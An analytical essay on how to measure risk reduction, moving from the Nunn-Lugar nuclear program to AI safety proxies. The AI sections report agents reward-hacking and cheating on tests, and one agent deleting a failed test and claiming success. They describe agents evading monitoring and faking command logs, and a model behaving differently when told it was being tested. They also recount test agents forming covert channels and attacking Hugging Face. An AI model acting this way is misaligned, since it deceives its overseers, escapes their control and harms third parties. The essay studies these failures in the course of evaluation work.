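In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in nonproliferation and national security, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) reports their estimates of the chance of four kinds of attack anywhere in the world.

| Attack | Five years, average | Five years, median | Ten years, average | Ten years, median |
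|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Major biological attack | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Major chemical attack | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb" | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

The average estimate in Lugar's survey for a nuclear attack within ten years happens to match Bunn's 29 percent. But Bunn estimated only the risk of nuclear terrorism, while Lugar asked about any attack with a nuclear explosion, including one by a government. About 79 percent of the respondents thought terrorists were the more likely attackers.

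The averages also hide wide disagreement. One respondent put the ten-year nuclear risk at zero and four put it at 100 percent. A few very high answers pulled the average well above the median, so the 29 percent figure overstates how worried the typical respondent was.

Lugar cautioned that his survey was not a scientific poll. He had chosen experts whose opinions he valued, and *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that he telephoned some of them himself to encourage them to answer. The respondents included Sam Nunn and Ashton Carter, who had helped create the program. More than a quarter of the group named Nunn-Lugar or one of its objectives as the world's top nonproliferation priority, and nobody thought their country was spending too much on nonproliferation.

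Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), in the literature appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that most people who cited the survey ignored Lugar's caution. A Bellona headline, for example, gave the chance of a "nuclear terrorist act" in the next decade as 70 percent, which was Lugar's upper figure for all four kinds of attack combined. Carl Bialik of the Wall Street Journal was more skeptical. He argued that arms experts are naturally inclined to overstate the danger, because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable, and that politicians who commission such forecasts usually want to raise the alarm. This is a reasonable suspicion about the group as a whole, but it doesn't give us a way to work out how much to lower the estimates.

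### What a quiet decade can show

None of the four kinds of attack had happened when Booker and colleagues wrote in 2024. The four experts who were certain of a nuclear attack were therefore wrong, but the absence of attacks is much weaker evidence about whether the other experts were wrong. If the chance of a nuclear attack in ten years was 29.2 percent, there was still a 70.8 percent chance that none would happen.

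The four forecasts together are a slightly harder test. If the risks were independent, the average answers implied a 20 percent chance that none of the attacks would happen in ten years. Lugar warned that the risks were not independent, and his combined estimate of up to a 70 percent chance of an attack leaves at least a 30 percent chance of none. An outcome with a 20 or 30 percent chance is mildly surprising, so the experts were probably too pessimistic, but the evidence is not strong.

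Their forecasts about governments were easier to check. The median expert expected four more countries to have nuclear weapons within ten years. By 2015 there was one, North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006. Before the first five years were over, one respondent called the survey's findings pessimistic in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009).

In 2004 Allison bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb somewhere by the end of 2014, and he lost. In Allison (2018), *Nuclear Terrorism*, he compares the result to one toss of a coin weighted to land on heads 51 percent of the time. A single tails is no reason to think the coin is weighted differently. He then put the odds of an attack before the end of 2024 at, again, at least 51 percent.

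That decade passed without one too. At Allison's odds, the chance of two quiet decades was 0.49², or 24 percent. Someone who at first thought his 51 percent and a risk of 5 percent per decade equally likely should now give his estimate a 21 percent chance of being the right one of the two. Two quiet decades are enough to make his estimate look doubtful, although Allison was right that only a lifetime of them could prove him wrong statistically, if proof means near certainty.

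The higher the forecast risk, the more strongly each year without an attack counts against it. Arms Control Wonk (2007) reported that the physicist Richard Garwin had put the annual risk at 20 percent that year, but suggested that 2 percent was more likely. At 20 percent a year, the chance of getting from 2007 to 2026 without an attack was about 1.4 percent. The absence of an attack is strong evidence against Garwin's estimate, moderate evidence against Allison's and weak evidence against Bunn's.

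They are weaker still as evidence about the program. Bayes' rule describes how to update beliefs: multiply the initial probability of each explanation by the chance that it would produce what happened, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100 percent. Suppose there are three explanations, all equally likely at first, with invented risks:

| Explanation | Risk per decade | Chance of a quiet decade | Belief before | Belief after one quiet decade | Belief after three |
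|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk was always low | 2% | 98% | 33.3% | 35.9% | 40.7% |
| The program cut a high risk | 5%, down from 20% | 95% | 33.3% | 34.8% | 37.1% |
| The risk was high and stayed high | 20% | 80% | 33.3% | 29.3% | 22.2% |

The third explanation slowly becomes less likely. The first two remain almost equally likely, even though the program achieved nothing in one and prevented three quarters of the danger in the other. If the program had cut the risk to exactly 2 percent, both would predict the same record, and no number of quiet decades would help distinguish them.

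Allison's article is subtitled "Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?", and he answers by listing what changed, such as the removal of bomb material from more than a dozen countries and the campaign against al Qaeda. This is better than counting years without a nuclear attack, because each item affects a step that a terrorist would have to take. But much of his list has nothing to do with Nunn-Lugar, so it also shows how many other explanations there are for the lack of an attack.

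### Where the break-even argument fails

Allison makes the break-even argument clearly. He writes that governments should take preventive measures whether the odds of an attack are 51 percent or 15 percent, because an attack would be devastating and the measures cost little. He is right for that range of odds. With a $4 trillion loss and a 15 percent risk, the $13 billion program had to remove only about one-fiftieth of the danger to break even, and it is hard to believe that putting alarms and vaults in places that had padlocks did less than that.

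The argument still works if the risk was a few percent per decade. At 1 percent it becomes debatable, because the program would have had to remove a third of the danger. At that risk and with the lower damage estimate, it could not have paid for itself in one decade even by removing all of the danger. Under this rule, the dispute is less about what the program achieved than about how great the danger was in the first place. This helps supporters, who no longer need to prove a large effect, but it is not evidence that the effect was above the threshold.

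The same arithmetic can justify almost any program. If the potential loss is large enough, the required reduction in risk is too small to observe, so no evidence could show that a program failed to achieve it. An official who wants $400 million for a new radiation detector can say that it needs to lower the risk of a $4 trillion attack by only 0.01 percentage points, and nobody could show that it falls short. Claims that sound modest individually can also be impossible together. If ten agencies each claimed to remove 5 percentage points from a 29 percent risk, they would be claiming to remove 50 points in total, which is more than the entire risk.

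The uncertainty also makes it hard to set a budget. Edieal Pinker, quoted by Baxter and colleagues, noted that 62 percent of Lugar's experts put the ten-year nuclear risk between 10 and 50 percent, and that the top of this range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom. Mueller would put the risk much lower. He accepts that small risks of huge disasters can deserve attention, but thinks some are small enough to ignore. He points out that few Americans worry about Britain attacking them with its submarine missiles, although such an attack could kill millions.

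Downes and Hobbs go further and argue that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", meaning there is so little relevant data that any number for it is misleading. They put it in the same category as an alien invasion. That comparison is too strong, because people have stolen bomb material and at least one terrorist group has looked for some. Governments also can't avoid estimating the risk, since any budget, including zero, implies some view of how large it is. But Downes and Hobbs are right that such models are most useful for finding out where people disagree, as with the 40 percent chance of building a bomb.

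Even with a perfect estimate of the danger, Congress could not use the break-even rule to choose which program to fund. Suppose two projects each cost $1 billion, and one lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points while the other lowers it by 0.05. At a loss of $4 trillion, $1 billion breaks even at 0.025 points, so both pass. But the first removes ten times as much risk, and a Congress with only $1 billion to spend should choose it. A program can also pass as a whole when some of its parts would fail. The program may have been worth $13 billion even though the two Russian fuel plants were a waste of money.

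Choosing between options requires estimates of how much risk each removes per dollar, and these are easy to get wrong. Bunn's article compares security upgrades with a counterterrorism policy that eliminates 20 percent of the terrorist groups and makes the rest 40 percent less likely to succeed. The upgrades cut the ten-year risk from 29 to 14 percent and the policy cuts it to about 15 percent, so the two are practically equal. The article reports 9.4 percent for the policy because its calculation starts from 0.034, the annual risk of an attack, when it should start from 0.056, the chance of success per attempt. The article also gives no costs for either option, so even the correct figures can't show which removes more risk per dollar.

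## Can the same measures be used to judge AI risk reduction?

As with Nunn-Lugar, nobody can observe the catastrophes that funding for AI safety work prevents, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or acting outside its developer's control. So funders count other things, such as how often a model cheats in tests or how many companies have published safety plans.

### Earlier comparisons with nuclear weapons

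*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. The lessons concern the early governance of new technologies, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) argues that this debate is sometimes too selective, and finds some parallels with the history of arms control valuable and others irrelevant. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, recommends learning from the U.S.-Soviet SALT arms talks, which let each side monitor the other with less reliance on inspectors.

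*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares nuclear weapons and AI by their possible consequences and argues that they differ mainly in how fast they spread. A nuclear bomb requires rare materials and complex facilities, but anyone can copy an AI model cheaply once its developer releases it.

These works compare weapons, treaties and institutions. This section extends their comparison to a narrower question raised by CTR's experience with measurement, which is whether the counts that worked or failed for missiles and vaults would do the same for AI.

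### Four measures of AI safety

| AI measure | What it counts | Closest CTR measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior in tests | Share of runs in which a model cheats or breaks a rule | Exercises at laboratories | Whether the model behaves the same way in real use |
| Security level for model weights | Kinds of attacker the defenses should stop | Storage sites upgraded | Whether the defenses work |
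| Reported incidents | Failures that companies disclose | Trafficking databases | How many failures nobody notices or reports |
| Published safety frameworks | Companies with a written plan | Ratings of laboratory rules | Whether anyone follows the plan |

On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that covers 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly. The result is the share of runs in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and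 finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

The rate at which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks is a direct measure of efforts to stop that cheating, the kind of measure the National Academy of Sciences ranked highest. For efforts to prevent a catastrophe, it is a proxy, and its value depends on whether small cheats predict large ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes that argument in its headline, and there is some evidence for it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in an Anthropic study from August, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. But the study doesn't show how much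 the risk of disaster changes with the cheating rate, and nobody can say that a model with a score of 0.8 percent is ten times less likely to cause a disaster than one with 8 percent.

The score also depends on the test. Gray Swan measured the same rate, 4.1 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5 on another benchmark.

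The result can also depend on how cheating is defined. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the test measured "your ability to play chess" and left a chess program available to it. The model used the program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined ability as what the model could work out for itself, it used the program in none of five attempts. The model may have been cheating in the first version, or the rule may have been unclear.

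Some government evaluators are careful to state the limits of their figures. NIST, the U.S. standards agency, presents its cheating figures as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, treats its figures as minimums because its automated monitor can miss cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives AISI's cheating rates for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, which range from 7.8 to 14.1 percent.

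A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. In 2024 the research organization RAND proposed five security levels for weights. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop, which makes it more informative than the Scorecard's count of upgraded storage sites, but it still doesn't measure whether weights are stolen.

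Thefts of model weights would also be harder to discover than thefts of uranium, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory can't reveal the theft. Attackers also improve, so a company that reached a given security level two years ago and has changed nothing since may no longer meet it. A staged theft, in which outsiders try to copy a dummy file, would be better evidence than a checklist, though it would not show what a real thief would do with the model.

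**Incident reports.** California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An incident is closer to harm than a test score, because something has actually gone wrong. But the number of reports depends on how many incidents companies notice, as these invented figures show:

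| | Actual incidents | Share noticed and reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Second year | 50 | 60% | 30 |

Reports rise by half while incidents fall by half. A government that punished the company for its 30 reports would discourage better monitoring.

Researchers can reduce this dependence on companies by sampling ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions of real work with coding agents, rather than staged scenarios. About 2 percent of the sessions contained severe cases of misrepresenting success, and about another 2 percent contained severe cases of evading monitoring. One agent deleted a software test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set. The sessions came from a public dataset and the research group's own work, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

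**Safety frameworks.** SB 53 also makes developers publish frameworks describing how they will manage severe risks. Counting these frameworks is the weakest of the four measures because, once the law requires them, the count mainly shows who complies. A company can also rewrite its thresholds as its models approach them, which would hide a missed commitment much as the Scorecard's moving targets hid missed deadlines. A list of each commitment, who checked it and what they found would be more useful.

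### What the Hugging Face break-in reveals

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can break into software through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages for each other on Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat.

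*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They count about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

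OpenAI had received several warnings by then. The dates in this table come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents kept sharing information through Artifactory |
| June 27 | Responders traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
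| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI took the server offline, made fixes and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and stopped the test |

OpenAI staff had therefore seen an improvised message board about eight weeks before the company linked its agents to the attack. The alarms worked, but people misjudged what they meant. A count of installed monitoring tools would not have revealed this failure, just as the count of secured Russian buildings could not show whether anyone was watching the cameras.

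The detected incident also led investigators to others that had gone unnoticed. When OpenAI searched its older records, it found that agents had sometimes used improvised channels during training, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had risen sharply over one training run. The incidents that come to light are probably the more conspicuous ones. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own servers, but a smaller company with weaker monitoring might have missed it.

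The number of undetected incidents is much harder to determine. Wijk and colleagues did estimate how complete their own records were, by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their records included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity.

Biologists compare two samples in a similar way to estimate how many animals live in an area, and investigators could do the same for incidents. Suppose two monitoring systems work independently. One catches 40 incidents, the other catches 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second system caught 12 of the first one's 40, or 30 percent, so its own 30 catches suggest a total of

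30 ÷ 0.30 = 100 incidents

The two lists contain 58 different incidents, which leaves about 42 that neither system caught. If both systems tend to miss the same quiet incidents, the overlap will be larger and the estimate too low. With 24 incidents on both lists, the same calculation gives a total of 50.

AI monitors may well share blind spots, particularly if they are versions of the same model. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on that model. Sol often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators found faked records of commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These were small, obvious trials, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

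The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and the agreed questions did not include whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, which matters most for estimating undetected incidents. Commenters on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticized these limits. One argued that the report was not independent at all, because OpenAI could remove material from it. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, but they acknowledged that worries about discouraging future invitations had affected some of their editing decisions. CTR's auditors worked under a similar constraint, since they could inspect only what Russia agreed to show them.

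The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. One of the investigators wrote in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that this warning shot might be the last. If so, a future year without reported incidents could mean that agents had become either safer or better at hiding.

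### Where the comparison fails

CTR could report its progress as a share of a known stock of weapons. AI has no such stock, since developers keep releasing new models, and Gray Swan alone has published reports on 78. AI safeguards may also be less permanent than the destruction of a silo, because a safeguard that works on one model may fail on its successor.

The models also keep getting more capable, which changes what a given rate of misbehavior means. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its frequency stays constant. Expected harm depends on the number of runs, the rate of misbehavior and the damage each case does. Suppose a company cuts its rate from 4 percent to 1 percent, while the number of runs grows tenfold and the average damage doubles:

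(1 ÷ 4) × 10 × 2 = 5

The expected harm is now five times higher, even though the published score has fallen by three quarters.

Nuclear security also had a bottleneck that AI lacks. Every plot to build a nuclear bomb needs fissile material, so guarding that material helps against all of them. The dangers in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* include runaway automation, agents that act without regard to human intentions, and people who use models for biological or cyber attacks. A safeguard that prevents one of these may do nothing about another. Better protection of model weights, for example, would not have kept OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. Unless evaluators agree on how harm would happen, they can't agree on which proxy matters most.

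A model may also behave differently when it has signs that it is being tested. peralice gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line to the instructions saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the results very tentative. They show that Fable 5.2 responds to being told about a test, but not whether it can recognize one unaided. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so its low cheating rates on obvious traps may make it look more honest than it is.

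This difference from CTR is one of degree, because the Pentagon's disease exercises probably also showed laboratory staff at their best. A missile silo, however, was the same whether or not inspectors were present.

### Where AI is easier to measure

Researchers can run the same AI model on the same task with and without a safeguard, whereas nobody could rerun the 1990s without Nunn-Lugar. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The strictest version, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. This is much better evidence of causation than anything in the Scorecard, because nearly everything except the instructions stayed the same.

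The warnings in the experiment also had side effects. Four models cheated more under some of them, and cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the computers that ran the test. This shift resembles nuclear thieves turning to the black market when guards improve. Counting only web searches before and after the warnings would have exaggerated the benefit.

OpenAI made a similar comparison after the Hugging Face attack. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its public products made models over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. The company was testing its own safeguards after an embarrassing failure, so it would be valuable for outside researchers to repeat the experiments. The result applies only when the safeguards are on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without them because OpenAI wanted to measure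 the models' full abilities.

Rare failures are also easier to study in AI models because tests can be repeated thousands of times, whereas no one could test a warhead depot against thousands of real thieves. If a model has no failures in *n* independent runs, the upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 percent confidence. That limit is 2.4 percent after 125 runs without a failure and 0.1 percent after 3,000. It applies only to the conditions tested, and may not hold if the model behaves differently elsewhere.

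Researchers can also run new tests on an old model if the developer keeps it available, which would give them the kind of baseline that Russia's nuclear sites lacked. Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

These comparisons measure the effect of a safeguard, not of the grant that paid for it or the law that required it. Suppose a foundation funds a monitoring tool that cuts cheating by three quarters. If the developer would have built the same tool six months later, the grant deserves credit for only six months of protection, just as CTR deserves only partial credit for missiles that Russia would have scrapped anyway. Laws are even harder to evaluate. The RAISE Act's reporting duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so in principle researchers could compare companies just above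 and below that line, as Ganguli did with Soviet scientists. But far too few companies are near the line to give a reliable result.

### Are these proxies good enough to guide funding?

Funders can't wait for proof that a project prevented a catastrophe. They can't use the break-even rule to choose between two projects, but test results can help. If one safeguard removes three quarters of one kind of cheating and another removes a tenth, a funder has good reason to prefer the first, at least if the costs are similar. The range in Gray Swan's results, from 0.8 to 62.8 percent, is also too wide to dismiss as noise. A company choosing an agent for important work would be foolish to ignore it, even without knowing how the scores relate to catastrophe. InternetUA notes that most public safety data come from the developers, so outside tests also add independent evidence.

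The objection is that people and models adapt to whatever is rewarded. Developers who want to rank higher in the table can train their models on similar scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes this harder but does not prevent it. Funders may also shift money to work that produces a number, as the National Academy of Sciences warned about CTR. A project to obtain access for outside investigators might do more good than another benchmark, but it would not produce a score.

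Measurement can add to the danger. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test was meant to reveal dangerous abilities, but it gave persistent agents impossible goals with some safeguards switched off, which led to a real attack.

The objection is strongest when a funder pays for the score itself, and weaker when the score is one of several checks on a specific safeguard. CTR's record suggests four conditions for using a proxy in AI:

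1. There is a stated path from the measure to a particular harm. Guarding fissile material met this condition.
2. It is hard to improve the number without improving safety. Destroying a silo met this condition, but publishing a framework does not.
3. Outsiders can check the result. Inspectors could confirm that a silo was gone, but the Pentagon could not independently count warhead shipments.
4. Results in tests match results in ordinary use. Samples like Zhang's can help check this for AI agents.

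Misbehavior rates meet the third condition when an outside group runs the tests, but it is uncertain how well they meet the fourth, especially for models that behave differently when they detect signs of a test. A security level is clearly linked to one harm, the theft of a model, but it takes staged attacks to show that the defenses work. Incident reports are based on real events but fail the second condition, because a company can lower its count by looking less carefully. Regulators could partly correct this by requiring companies to report how many agent runs they monitored and how often their monitors caught violations planted as a test.
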